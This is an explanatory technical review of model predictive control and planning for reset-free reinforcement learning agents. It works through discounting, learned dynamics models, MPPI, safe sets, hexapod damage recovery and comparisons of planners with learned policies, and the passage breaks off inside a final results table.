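# Model predictive control for reset-free reinforcement learning agents that must act safely

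## Background: resets, learned dynamics models and model predictive control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In most research, the agent gets many attempts. When a simulated robot falls over, for example, the simulator puts it back on its feet and the next attempt begins. A reset-free agent has only one continuous run, so a robot that rolls into a ditch has to keep learning from there.

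Model predictive control (MPC), a method from control engineering, seems well suited to reset-free agents. An MPC controller uses a model that predicts the results of actions to search for a good short sequence of them. It carries out only the beginning of that sequence, then searches again from the new state. Because the controller searches before it acts, the search can reveal a dead end before the agent enters it. It is hard to determine how much a reset-free agent needs this kind of planning, how planning can keep it safe, and how much reward it gives up for safety, partly because the terms "reset-free" and "safe" cover several different problems.

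### States, actions, rewards and resets

At each moment the environment is in some state. For a walking robot, the state might include the angle and speed of every joint, along with the height and tilt of the body. The agent picks an action, such as a set of motor commands. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. To get the robot to cover ground, a designer might set the reward equal to its forward speed. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, and the agent usually doesn't know them at the start.

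A policy is a function that maps the current state directly to an action. In current work it is usually a neural network, and learning a policy means adjusting the network until its actions earn a lot of reward.

In an episodic task, an outside intervention periodically stops the interaction and returns the agent or its surroundings to a starting state. This intervention is called a reset, and the period between two resets is an episode. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) put the usual gap between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds or minutes of operation. Resetting this often takes no effort in a simulator, but with a real robot somebody has to walk over and pick it up. Sharma and colleagues suggest that one intervention every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or every few hours to few days, is closer to what people could reasonably arrange.

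A continuing task has no episodes. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management and portfolio management as examples, where no one can reset the environment to an earlier state.

Resets also make learning easier, as Wan and colleagues found when they removed them. They ran four standard policy-learning algorithms for 3 million steps on simulated robots, both without resets and with rare random ones, and the runs with resets mostly produced much better policies. In a task where a humanoid had to get up off the floor, one algorithm without resets stayed in a small, low-reward region for long stretches, although a way out always existed. In a swimming task, the angle at the front of the swimmer drifted from 0 to about −50 radians over the first million steps, so the network kept receiving inputs unlike any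 in its past data. When the researchers wrapped the angle into a single turn, without changing the physics, three of the four algorithms improved by 347% or more.

A sink state is a state that the agent cannot leave, or can leave only with great difficulty, and in which reward and learning stall. The humanoid on the floor was in a mild sink. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has a complete one because it cannot stand up again after a fall. Wan and colleagues excluded such environments from their no-reset tests because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy where a single wrong action may be irreversible. A sink need not involve damage. Sharma and colleagues describe a robot arm that pushes an object beyond its own reach. Trial and error works poorly with sinks because the agent would have to enter one to learn about it, and no later trial would be useful.

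### Reward in a run that never ends

Within an episode the agent can simply aim for the largest total reward. In an endless run the total may grow without limit under a good policy and under a mediocre one, which makes totals useless for comparison. The common fix is to discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state under a given policy is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward. A value function, usually a neural network, estimates this value. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that discounting amounts to assuming that the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. The expected length of the run is then about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to 2 seconds, even though the machine should run for years.

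This is why some researchers object to discounting in continuing tasks. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) faults it for favouring short-term gains over long-term performance. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that greedily maximising discounted value does not maximise average reward, and that common algorithms arrive at different policies depending on the designer's choice of γ. In problems small enough to solve exactly, a γ close enough to 1 removes the conflict. The objection is stronger for large problems because they require approximation.

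The alternative is average reward, which is the total reward over h steps divided by h, in the limit as h grows. It doesn't require choosing γ, but any finite stretch of behaviour, good or bad, doesn't affect the average. An agent that earns high rewards for a year and then enters a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0, has a long-run average of 0. A long period of poor performance during learning doesn't lower the average either. Researchers who care about that period use regret, which is how much less reward the agent has earned by a given time than an agent that knew the dynamics from the start would have.

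Most deep reinforcement learning still discounts future rewards, and designers raise the discount factor γ towards 1 when they want the agent to give more weight to distant rewards. But all the algorithms that Wan and colleagues tested did poorly on continuing tasks when γ was large. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward helped a good deal, though performance on their larger tasks still fell as γ approached 1.

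### Training without resets, living one life, staying safe

A robot learning to close a door must also learn to open it if nobody reopens it between attempts, so that it can keep practising. In what Sharma and colleagues call the deployment setting, the robot trains without resets and researchers judge it by how its policy performs in ordinary episodes. What it does to the door during training does not count against it. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) adopts the same set-up, with resets ranging from once every few hundred thousand steps to only once, at the beginning.

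A cleaning robot that learns in the house where it works is in what Sharma and colleagues call the continuing setting. They score the robot by its average reward over its whole life, so floors it leaves dirty while learning lower its score. This is harder than being scored only after a practice period, and they treat it as the setting to aim for when an agent operates continually in a changing environment.

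Never breaking a safety constraint is a separate requirement. A constraint is a limit on states or actions, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from a wall. The tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguishes hard constraints, which must hold at every step, from the looser constraints common in reinforcement learning, which cap the expected total of some violation cost. An agent can stay under the cap and still crash occasionally. A robot that never moves may satisfy every hard constraint while earning no reward, so satisfying them is not evidence that an agent performs well over its lifetime.

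Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, call safe and reset-free learning "fundamentally different, albeit related", because the states that call for a reset include some that are merely undesirable. A robot stacking blocks can smash into the table, which is dangerous, but it can also knock a block onto the floor, which harms nobody and still ends the task. The problems are similar enough that one can treat every state that would require human rescue as unsafe and then apply safe learning methods, which is roughly what they do.

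Most safe-learning methods that come with proofs assume that every episode starts from the same distribution of states, which requires someone to reset the robot. Without resets, each attempt starts wherever the last one stopped, so a poor decision also gives the next attempt a poor starting state.

Nguyen and Cheng's algorithm allows resets but makes them rare. Under their assumptions, the lost reward and the number of resets both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. One assumption is that every episode starts in a state from which some policy could avoid a reset. They note that for a single endless run, theoretical results usually depend on the stronger assumption that there are no absorbing states (states the agent cannot leave) or that the agent knows where they are. They also warn that if resets are available and the objective counts only reward, an agent may use resets to earn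 more.

### Learning a model of the dynamics

A learned dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) describe an early method using neural networks in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*. They had simulated robots take random actions and recorded each state, action and following state. They trained a network to predict the change in state, because the next state is almost the same as the current one over a short time step and the effect of the action is hard to pick out. Training minimised the average squared error of these predictions. The robots then acted using the model, and the researchers retrained it on the old and new data together, because purposeful movement leads to states that random actions rarely reach.

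A plain neural network gives a single prediction, with no indication of whether its training data included states similar to the current one. An agent that can't be reset after a failure therefore needs a measure of model uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the dynamics that more data would reduce. More data would not reduce random noise, such as a foot slipping on loose gravel.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches such a measure to every prediction. It starts from a kernel κ, a function that fixes how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. An input z here is a state and an action together. Given training outputs y (with the prior guess set to zero), the prediction at a new input z is a normal distribution with

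mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = κ(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k holds those between the training inputs and z, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise. With a single training point, κ(z, z) = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the variance is 1 − k²/1.01. At the training point itself k = 1 and the variance falls to about 0.01. Further off, where k = 0.5, it is 0.75. Far away, where k = 0, it is back at 1, and the data have taught the model nothing.

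Fitting the model takes time that grows with the cube of the number of data points, as Schoellig and colleagues note, and badly chosen kernel settings can make the model confident and wrong. With a suitable kernel, the planner can use the model's uncertainty directly. In one of their examples, a simulated car crosses bumpy ground under a speed limit of 0.6, and the planner adds a margin of β standard deviations to each predicted speed. The car broke the limit with β = 0. Raising β to 2 shrank the violations but increased the cost of the trip. Extra data from the unmapped stretch of ground then lowered the cost again with no violations, so in this case some of the increase came from a lack of data.

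Ensembles are the usual substitute when the model is a neural network. The designer trains several networks on the same task, typically from different random starting weights, and compares their predictions. The predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce, so their spread serves as a rough measure of model uncertainty. However, several networks can agree on a wrong answer, and Schoellig and colleagues still consider it difficult to get reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks.

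Planning needs predictions many steps ahead, and a one-step model supplies them by taking its own output as the next input. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout. The second prediction starts from a state that is already slightly off, the third from one that is further off, and so on. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the dynamics multiply any existing error by L at every step. After h steps the error can reach

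0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

For 20 steps this comes to 0.05 if L = 0.8 and to 1.87 if L = 1.2.

Trained networks behave in much the same way. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) fitted networks to simple artificial systems in which they could set how strongly the dynamics damped or amplified a disturbance. In clearly stable systems, the error soon levelled off. In truly unstable ones, it grew so fast that they could not plot it. The choice of network and training method mattered less than the system itself. Balancing a pole or a quadrotor means holding an unstable position, and keeping a legged robot upright presumably does too. Long predictions are therefore least reliable in tasks where the agent needs to predict a fall.

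*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error as a problem for world models, which are neural dynamics models that predict in a compressed representation of observations such as images. Ensembles and short horizons help, but no remedy removes it. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward also favours plans whose reward the model overestimates, so the errors do not cancel out as they might in a random sample.

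### The MPC loop and one MPPI update

MPC limits the damage from an imperfect model by planning again at every step from the measured state, so the prediction errors of one plan do not carry over into the next. At each step, the controller reads the current state, searches for the sequence of H actions with the highest predicted reward, where H is the horizon, and executes only the first action. Nagabandi and colleagues searched by generating random action sequences, rolling each one out in the model, and keeping the best, which is about the simplest method possible.

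*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) contrasts ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces one global policy from experience, with MPC, which solves a new optimisation problem online using an explicit model. The planner can therefore take on a new goal as soon as the reward function changes, but it has to run a search at each step, where a policy needs one pass through a network. Replanning also corrects errors only after they have happened, so it cannot prevent a fall if the first action is a step off a ledge.

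Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a more refined search that averages many candidate plans instead of keeping only the best. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, set it out in detail and used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car hard around a dirt track. They wrote it in terms of costs. In the reward form that *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) uses, one update with a fixed noise level goes like this:

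1. Take the current plan, a sequence of H actions left over from the previous step.
2. Make K copies and add random Gaussian noise to every action in each copy.
3. Roll each copy out through the model and add up its predicted rewards to get a return R. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) also adds a terminal value, an estimate of the reward that follows the last step of the plan.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(R/λ), then divide by the sum of all these weights so that they add up to 1.
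5. Replace the plan with the weighted average of the copies.
6. Execute the first action, shift the others forward one place, fill the gap at the end, and begin again.

With three copies, returns of 6, 5 and 3, and λ = 1, the weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the noise changed the first action by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4 respectively, the update changes it by about +0.13. The temperature λ controls how strongly the average favors copies with higher returns. At λ = 10 the weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, close to a plain average. At λ = 0.1 almost all the weight goes to the best copy. Averaging a plan that passes a tree on the left with one that passes it on the right can produce a plan that hits the tree.

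The method needs no derivatives, so the score can include a sudden large penalty for leaving the track. But it needs a lot of simulation. Williams and colleagues calculate that 1,200 rollouts of 2.5 seconds, at 40 decisions a second, require about 4.8 million model evaluations every second, which they ran in parallel on a graphics processor. They also kept a small share of the samples, under 1%, independent of the old plan, because a hard knock can make that plan useless and the search then needs somewhere else to start. *RAIBO-Wagon* (2026) applies the same method to a legged robot that tows a wagon, repeating the update with less and less noise as the plan settles.

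A penalty in the score keeps the agent safe only if the model predicts the accident and the accident falls within the planning horizon. Even with a perfect model, an accident can fall beyond that horizon.

### Running or walking

Suppose a robot can walk or run. Walking gives a reward of 1 per step and can go on forever. Running gives a reward of 2 per step for three steps, but the robot cannot stop once it has started. After the third step it falls and cannot get up, and it receives 0 from then on. The robot has an exact model of these dynamics and rewards.

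If an instant reset with no penalty follows every fall, running is the better choice because it earns a reward of 2 per step, while walking earns 1. If each reset subtracted c from the reward, running would earn (6 − c)/3 per step, and walking would be better once c exceeded 3. Wan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulated robots. In tasks where a fall brought a reset and a penalty of 10, agents trained on the continuing task earned more than agents trained in episodes by accepting more frequent resets. Raising the penalty made resets rarer.

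Now take the resets away and let an MPC planner choose between running at once and walking throughout.

| Situation | Running | Walking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reset after each fall (reward per step) | 2 | 1 | Run |
| No resets, horizon 3 | 6 | 3 | Run |
| No resets, horizon 6 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| No resets, horizon 7 | 6 | 7 | Walk |
| No resets, horizon 3, γ = 0.9, correct terminal value | 5.42 | 10 | Walk |
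| No resets, every plan must end upright | Excluded | Equal to the horizon | Walk |

With a horizon of three steps, the planner chooses running, which leaves the robot unable to continue. The model's predictions are correct, but the plan ends before that outcome occurs. Without discounting, the planner chooses walking only if the horizon is at least seven steps.

That figure depends on which plans the planner can consider. If it can also plan to walk first and run later, a horizon of 4 is enough to change the first action, because 1 + 6 = 7 is greater than 6. But the plan it picks still ends in a fall. The robot stays up only because it replans after each step and postpones the run every time. If a new plan came late and the robot kept following the old one, it would fall.

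A longer horizon does not reliably fix this problem. If running earned a reward of 20 per step, running immediately would score higher than walking at every horizon up to 59 steps. Most MPC work that Lambert and colleagues surveyed in 2022 used horizons of 20 to 30 steps, and compounding error makes it unwise to predict much further with a learned model in an unstable system.

A terminal value function addresses the problem by adding the discounted value of the plan's final state to the plan's return. With γ = 0.9, three steps of walking give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The robot is still upright, and walking forever from there has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, discounted to 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which brings the total to 10. Running gives a total of only 2 × 2.71 = 5.42, because it leaves the robot on the ground, a state with value 0, so the same three-step planner now chooses to walk.

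When γ is below about 0.79, running has a higher discounted return than walking, so even a planner with a perfectly accurate terminal value would choose to run. At γ = 0.7, running scores 4.38 and walking scores 3.33. Average reward does not favor running in this way, because one permanent fall brings the average to 0. The planner also needs a correct value for a fallen robot, but an agent that has never fallen has no data on falls and must extrapolate that value.

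A safe set avoids that question. It is a region in which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely without breaking a constraint. In the example, the safe set is "upright", the states from which the walking controller can carry on forever. A robot in the middle of a run is outside this set even before its body hits the ground, because it is already certain to fall. Schoellig and colleagues make the general point that a state can satisfy a constraint now and still make a future violation unavoidable. Requiring every plan to end in the safe set rules out running, as well as walking first and running later, at any horizon, even one or two steps. The planner does not need a penalty for falling, but it does need a controller that can keep the robot upright and a model that correctly predicts whether a plan ends in the safe set. With further conditions, control theorists can also prove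 recursive feasibility, the property that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later step.

The rule can reduce reward. Where resets are free, it would limit the robot to a reward of 1 per step when 2 was available, and rule out any other manoeuvre that ended in a state the known controller could not handle, including some that would have turned out fine.

The agent in this example needs foresight, which can come either from a search at the moment of decision or from training beforehand. A policy that outputs "walk" whenever the robot is upright does exactly as well as planning and needs no search. Experiments have given mixed results on whether training without resets produces such a policy.

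## A damaged six-legged robot that learns while it walks

When a robot loses a leg somewhere people can't safely go, nobody can return it to a starting point each time it tries a new way of walking. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016; journal version 2018) presents an algorithm for this situation. The main test robot had six legs and 18 motorised joints, and it had to reach a series of target points with undiagnosed damage and without anyone picking it up.

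An earlier method, Intelligent Trial and Error, could get a damaged hexapod walking again in about two minutes by testing gaits from a library prepared in simulation. But it worked in separate episodes and looked for a single good gait. Reset-free Trial-and-Error (RTE) keeps the library and adds a planner that accounts for the robot's surroundings. A robot facing a wall, for example, should experiment with movements likely to take it backwards.

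### Choosing a three-second movement

The library comes first, before any damage. Each joint of the hexapod follows a smoothed square wave once a second, and 36 numbers set the size and timing of these waves. Searching through 36 numbers on a damaged robot would take far too many trials, so Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues searched in a simulation of the intact robot. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. It goes like this:

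1. Divide the floor around the robot into a grid.
2. Run random settings of the 36 numbers for three seconds each, and store each setting in the cell where the robot ends up.
3. Pick a stored setting, change it at random and simulate the result.
4. Keep the new setting if its cell is empty or if it scores better than the one already there. The score measures how closely the robot's final heading matches a smooth curve to that point.
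5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

After 100,000 simulations this library, called a repertoire, held about 1,500 movements, each with a predicted change in position and heading.

Many of these predictions are wrong once a leg is missing. RTE corrects them with Gaussian processes that start from the simulator's prediction M(a) for a movement a, where the earlier formula started from zero:

predicted outcome = M(a) + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(observed outcomes − simulated outcomes)

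Suppose the robot tries one movement and stops 20 cm short of where the simulator predicted. With the paper's kernel settings, and ignoring noise, the model then predicts a shortfall of about 7 cm for a movement whose simulated end point is 12 cm from that of the first. At 24 cm, the correction is under half a centimetre. Each trial therefore corrects only a small part of the repertoire. For the rest, the model still uses the intact robot's predictions, with high uncertainty.

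RTE chooses a movement using Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by random sampling. Starting from the robot's measured position, the search picks a movement, draws a random outcome from the Gaussian process prediction, picks another movement from there, and so on. It repeats this 20,000 times, favoring branches that have scored well, and then chooses the initial movement with the highest average return. A quick path search on a coarse grid map gives the tree search a rough direction, so that it tries fewer movements that lead the wrong way.

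The robot carries out the chosen movement for three seconds and stops. RTE then updates the model with the result and plans again from the new position. This is the MPC loop with much longer time steps, and nothing corrects the robot's course during the three seconds. The paper calls each movement an "episode", although no reset follows it.

### Collisions as a cost

The planner receives a reward of 100 for reaching a target, −1,000 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9 per movement. Only the collision penalty keeps the robot safe. Suppose the robot can either reach the target directly in one movement, with a probability p of hitting something, or take a completely safe detour of four movements. The direct route has an expected return of 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, and the detour has a return of 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9. The planner therefore chooses the direct route whenever p is below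 about 2.5%, a risk that a hard constraint on collisions would not allow.

Sampling the outcomes does add some caution. When the prediction of where a movement will end is uncertain, more of the sampled end points near a wall count as collisions, which lowers the movement's average return. But the state contains only the robot's position and heading, so the model can't represent a robot lying on its back, and the planner can't avoid movements that might tip it over.

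### What the repertoire and the learning added

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues compared RTE with two other planners. One used the same repertoire and search but never corrected the predictions. The other was a modified version of TEXPLORE, an earlier algorithm that also learns a model and plans with tree search, without needing resets. In *A Real-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Robot Control*, Hester, Quinlan and Stone (2011) had made this approach fast enough to control a real car's speed through its pedals, at 20 decisions a second. They ran acting, model learning and planning in parallel, so the slower computations never delayed the car's actions.

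The modified TEXPLORE used Gaussian processes but had no repertoire, so it had to learn from scratch what the controller settings did and plan over all of them. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues expected the original TEXPLORE to do worse on their tasks than this version.

The table shows the median number of movements needed per target.

| Robot and damage | Intact robot | RTE | Replanning without learning | Modified TEXPLORE | Runs |
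|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot, one wheel at half speed | 14.08 | 22.28 | 32.12 | 26.03 | 50 |
| Simulated hexapod, one leg shortened and one missing, flat ground, second repertoire | 7.12 | 11.75 | 18.6 | Reached no target | 50 |
| Physical hexapod, one leg missing, first arena | – | 13 | 28 | – | 5 |
| Physical hexapod, one leg missing, second arena | – | 18 | 25 | – | 5 |

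Learning from scratch came fairly close to RTE on the wheeled robot, which has only two numbers to control, but it failed completely on the hexapod, which has 36, even with 100 movements allowed per target. The repertoire therefore made the hexapod problem small enough to solve, and correcting the repertoire made the robot faster. RTE outperformed replanning alone in all twelve combinations of three kinds of simulated damage, two terrains and two repertoires. It recovered between 52% and 80% of the intact robot's speed in reaching targets, while replanning alone recovered between 38% and 68%.

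On the physical robot, learning also had to compensate for the simulator's errors, which may be why it more than halved the count in the first arena. Without learning, the robot tended to get stuck against the obstacle. However, five runs per arena is a small sample, and the gap was narrower in the second arena.

The experiments separate the effect of the repertoire from the effect of learning. But all three methods compared are planners, and none trains a policy, so the experiments can't show that a damaged robot has to plan.

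### How far the result carries

RTE relied on a known map and on a motion-capture system that tracked the robot's exact position. Choosing a movement took up to 40 or 50 seconds. At 40 seconds each, the 13 movements to a target in the first arena would take almost nine minutes to plan and 39 seconds to walk. The Gaussian processes also need more computation as a run goes on, which limits it to a few hundred movements and is a problem for a robot that should never stop learning.

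The model also assumes that a movement has the same effect wherever the robot starts it. That is reasonable if the robot stops between movements and the ground doesn't change much. RTE still worked on rough ground with a repertoire built for flat ground, but the results depended more on which repertoire it used.

That dependence on the repertoire turned out to be serious. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022), Allard, Smith and colleagues, including Chatzilygeroudis, ran RTE again on a real hexapod with its right middle leg removed, this time in a maze. They built four repertoires with the same procedure and ran each one four times. The robot needed a median of 28 movements to get through the maze with one repertoire and more than 50 with each of the others. The overall median was 53, partly because the robot could hardly turn left. RTE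 can only choose among movements that MAP-Elites happened to find for an intact body, so if most of them rely on the missing leg, better planning won't help much.

Allard and colleagues' own method builds movements in layers, so the robot can make the same turn with different combinations of legs. It needed a median of 26 movements to get through the maze. A larger single repertoire helped a little, reducing RTE's count to 46, but the robot then took about four times as long to finish because it had many more movements to search. In the simulated maze, robots occasionally flipped onto their backs or stalled in a corner, and neither method could rule out these states in advance. Allard and colleagues counted a run as failed after 80 movements, and the layered method had 78% fewer failures than standard RTE.

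### Damage recovery in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work on damage still resets the robot. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which simulated soft robots get nine attempts to recover, each from a fresh start. Other researchers have removed individual limitations of RTE.

One of these was the need for a simulator to build the repertoire. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, had a real four-legged robot learn a repertoire from five hours of its own movement. They then tested it with a disabled joint or leg, and their method beat the comparison methods in three of five real damage scenarios, with two runs each. A person still had to carry the robot back whenever it left the training area. The method in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) needs no precomputed repertoire and restores walking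 in under an hour.

Planning no longer has to be slow either. *LLA-MPPI* (Jung, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) runs many simulators in parallel, each assuming something different about the robot, such as a heavier load or a disabled leg. At every step, each simulator predicts the robot's latest motion, and an MPPI planner uses the one with the smallest recent error. When the researchers disabled a rear leg of a real quadruped while it was walking, the robot kept going and reached its goal, while the same planner with a fixed model did not. Across four simulated tasks, the method succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 74% for the best competing method and 98.5% for a planner given the true model.

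This planner chooses joint positions directly and works in real time, so it avoids RTE's fixed repertoire and long pauses. But an engineer has to list the possible kinds of damage beforehand. RTE needs no such list, which matters if the damage is unforeseen. Jung and colleagues enforce limits on the commands exactly but treat requirements on the robot's motion as costs.

In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) tested a simulated hexapod that tries up to ten gaits after damage, starting each from wherever the last one left it. Kim's method ranks gaits by their predicted quality minus a multiple of the uncertainty. The main comparison method adds a multiple of the uncertainty, which favours gaits with uncertain predictions. Over 108 tasks, the final gaits from Kim's method were better by 0.106 on a scale from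 0 to 1, and the share of very poor outcomes was 27.8 percentage points lower.

The two methods differ in other ways too, so removing only the uncertainty penalty is a more informative test. When Kim did this, final quality fell by 0.068. The robot still walked poorly after losing a leg or part of one. With locked joints, it ended up with a better gait than if it had carried on as before, but the trials slightly lowered its average quality over the whole recovery, although that difference was within the margin of error.

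Trained policies are the biggest challenge to the idea that a damaged robot should plan. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single neural network on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots. The network uses a long memory of recent movement to adjust to the body it controls, without search or further training. When the researchers locked one knee of a real quadruped, it tipped forwards at first, then walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it took 7 to 8 seconds to find a way to walk on what was left. The training had included neither kind of damage.

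*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) reports a policy trained to handle sudden loss of motor power and tested on a real 68 kg quadruped. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) instead retrained a simulated quadruped after it was damaged, restoring its walk in about four minutes on average.

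So a robot can recover its walk without planning each movement, and much faster than RTE did. LocoFormer's network was trained in simulation, where the robot could easily be reset after a fall. Even so, in a very unstable two-legged configuration, the real robot fell on its first trial and walked steadily only on the third. Adapting after a fall is no use to a robot that nobody can set upright. The network also only follows speed commands, so something else has to choose a route around the obstacles, whereas RTE's planner chose the route and the way of walking together.

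## Simulated walkers with a perfect model: planning compared with policy learning

The hexapod experiments compared planners only with other planners. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) compared planners with learned policies on simulated robots that act in one long run without resets. The planners searched in the true simulator and the policy learners chose their actions without any model, so errors in a learned model can't explain the differences between them. The paper's algorithm, Adaptive Online Planning (AOP), is a hybrid that plans with the simulator while learning a policy and a value function, and plans less where the learned parts seem reliable.

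### Worlds that change during the run

Three of the four test worlds contain walking robots: the one-legged Hopper, a Humanoid and a four-legged Ant. In the fourth, a moving point has to find its way through a maze. In the "changing worlds" version, each world changes during the run, and the agent's observations don't include the change. Hopper's target speed changes, one of the Humanoid's arms changes weight, the Ant loses the use of a joint, and the maze gets a new layout.

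If the target speed changes but the observed state doesn't, a policy keeps producing the old action until further training corrects it. A planner searches in a simulator that already contains the new target, so its next plan can aim for the right speed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes this as a general advantage of planning. In this test, the planners therefore acted with information about each change that the policies lacked.

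Lu and colleagues tested two standard policy-learning algorithms. TD3 stores past experience, uses it to estimate the return from each action, and adjusts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. PPO learns only from data the current policy has just collected and limits how far one update can change the policy.

### Adding a learned value to the end of the plan

On the planning side, plain MPC adds up the predicted rewards within its horizon and ignores everything after that. A stronger planner, POLO, adds a terminal value function. Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, designed it for an agent that already has an accurate model but can't work out in advance how to act in every state. It works like this:

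1. Use MPPI to find a good sequence of H actions, scoring each candidate by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of its last state.
2. Execute the first action and store the state.
3. Every so often, pick some stored states and run a new search from each one in the model.
4. Train an ensemble of value networks to predict the returns that these searches find.

POLO values a state at roughly the average of the networks' estimates plus a bonus for their disagreement, so the planner favours states whose value is still uncertain. In a maze without rewards, a 32-step planner with this bonus explored more of the space than a one-step version or an agent that moved at random. Optimism about unfamiliar states is riskier for a robot that could fall and never get up, because even with an accurate model, the planner can't detect a fall that would happen after the plan ends.

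The terminal value helped a simulated humanoid get up off the floor. With a short horizon, plain MPC sat the humanoid up quickly but didn't find the longer chain of movements needed to stand. POLO found it after 96 seconds of simulated experience and 24 processor-core hours. According to Lowrey and colleagues, an earlier policy-learning method needed about five days of experience and 128 core hours on similar tasks, though it had no model to plan with. POLO's value function was still too inaccurate to use without a long search, and choosing actions by looking only one step ahead gave poor results.

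The paper also bounds the loss that value errors can cause. If the value function is wrong by at most ε in any state, an agent that plans one step ahead can lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ) in discounted reward, which is 198ε at γ = 0.99. For planning H steps ahead, the paper states a limit of 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ), which is only 2.2ε at its horizon of 64. But that limit holds for a controller that carries out all 64 actions before it plans again. MPC replans after every action, and each new plan can end at a different overvalued state.

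The bound for MPC follows from the one-step bound. Planning H steps and executing one action is equivalent to planning one step with a value function that H − 1 steps of exact planning have already improved. The error of that value function is at most γᴴ⁻¹ε, so the one-step bound becomes 2γᴴε/(1 − γ), or about 105ε for H = 64. Planning 64 steps ahead therefore roughly halves the worst case, much less than the published formula suggests.

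### How AOP sets its horizon

AOP keeps the MPPI search and the ensemble of value functions and adds a policy trained with TD3. The policy supplies a starting guess for each plan. At most, AOP samples 40 action sequences of 80 steps and refines them in eight iterations, which takes 40 × 80 × 8 = 25,600 simulated steps to choose one action.

To avoid paying this price at every step, AOP varies the horizon between 1 and 80 steps using two signals. One is the disagreement between the value networks, a rough measure of their uncertainty. The other is the Bellman error, which measures whether a value estimate is consistent with what the simulator predicts next:

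Bellman error = | V(s) − (r + γV(s′)) |

Here V is the estimated value, s is the current state, r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. AOP plans further ahead when either signal is above its threshold and shortens the plan when both are low.

The walking robot from the background section shows why disagreement between the networks isn't enough on its own. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, every network may have learned that being upright is worth 10. The target for walking is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the Bellman error is 0. If the reward for walking drops to 0.5, every network still outputs 10, so disagreement stays at 0. But the target falls to 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and the Bellman error rises to 0.5. It rises only because the simulator includes the change immediately. An agent with a learned model would first have to detect the change.

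Both signals can also fail at the same time. In a maze that gives a reward only at the goal, networks that have never encountered the goal might all settle on a value of 0. Disagreement and error would then both be near zero, and AOP would stop planning far ahead while it still needed to search for the goal. That may be why Lu and colleagues set both thresholds to zero in the mazes with sparse rewards. With a threshold of zero, almost any disagreement or error triggers long plans, so AOP's adaptive horizon had little effect in those mazes.

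### What happened when the target speed was visible

These were the lifetime rewards in Hopper when the target speed changed without appearing in the observations:

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Lifetime reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learned policy | −13.1 |
| TD3 | Learned policy | −2.42 |
| Plain MPC | Search with eight iterations, no terminal value | −0.30 |
| POLO | Search with a terminal value | 0.57 |
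| AOP | Search of varying length with a terminal value and a policy | 0.48 |

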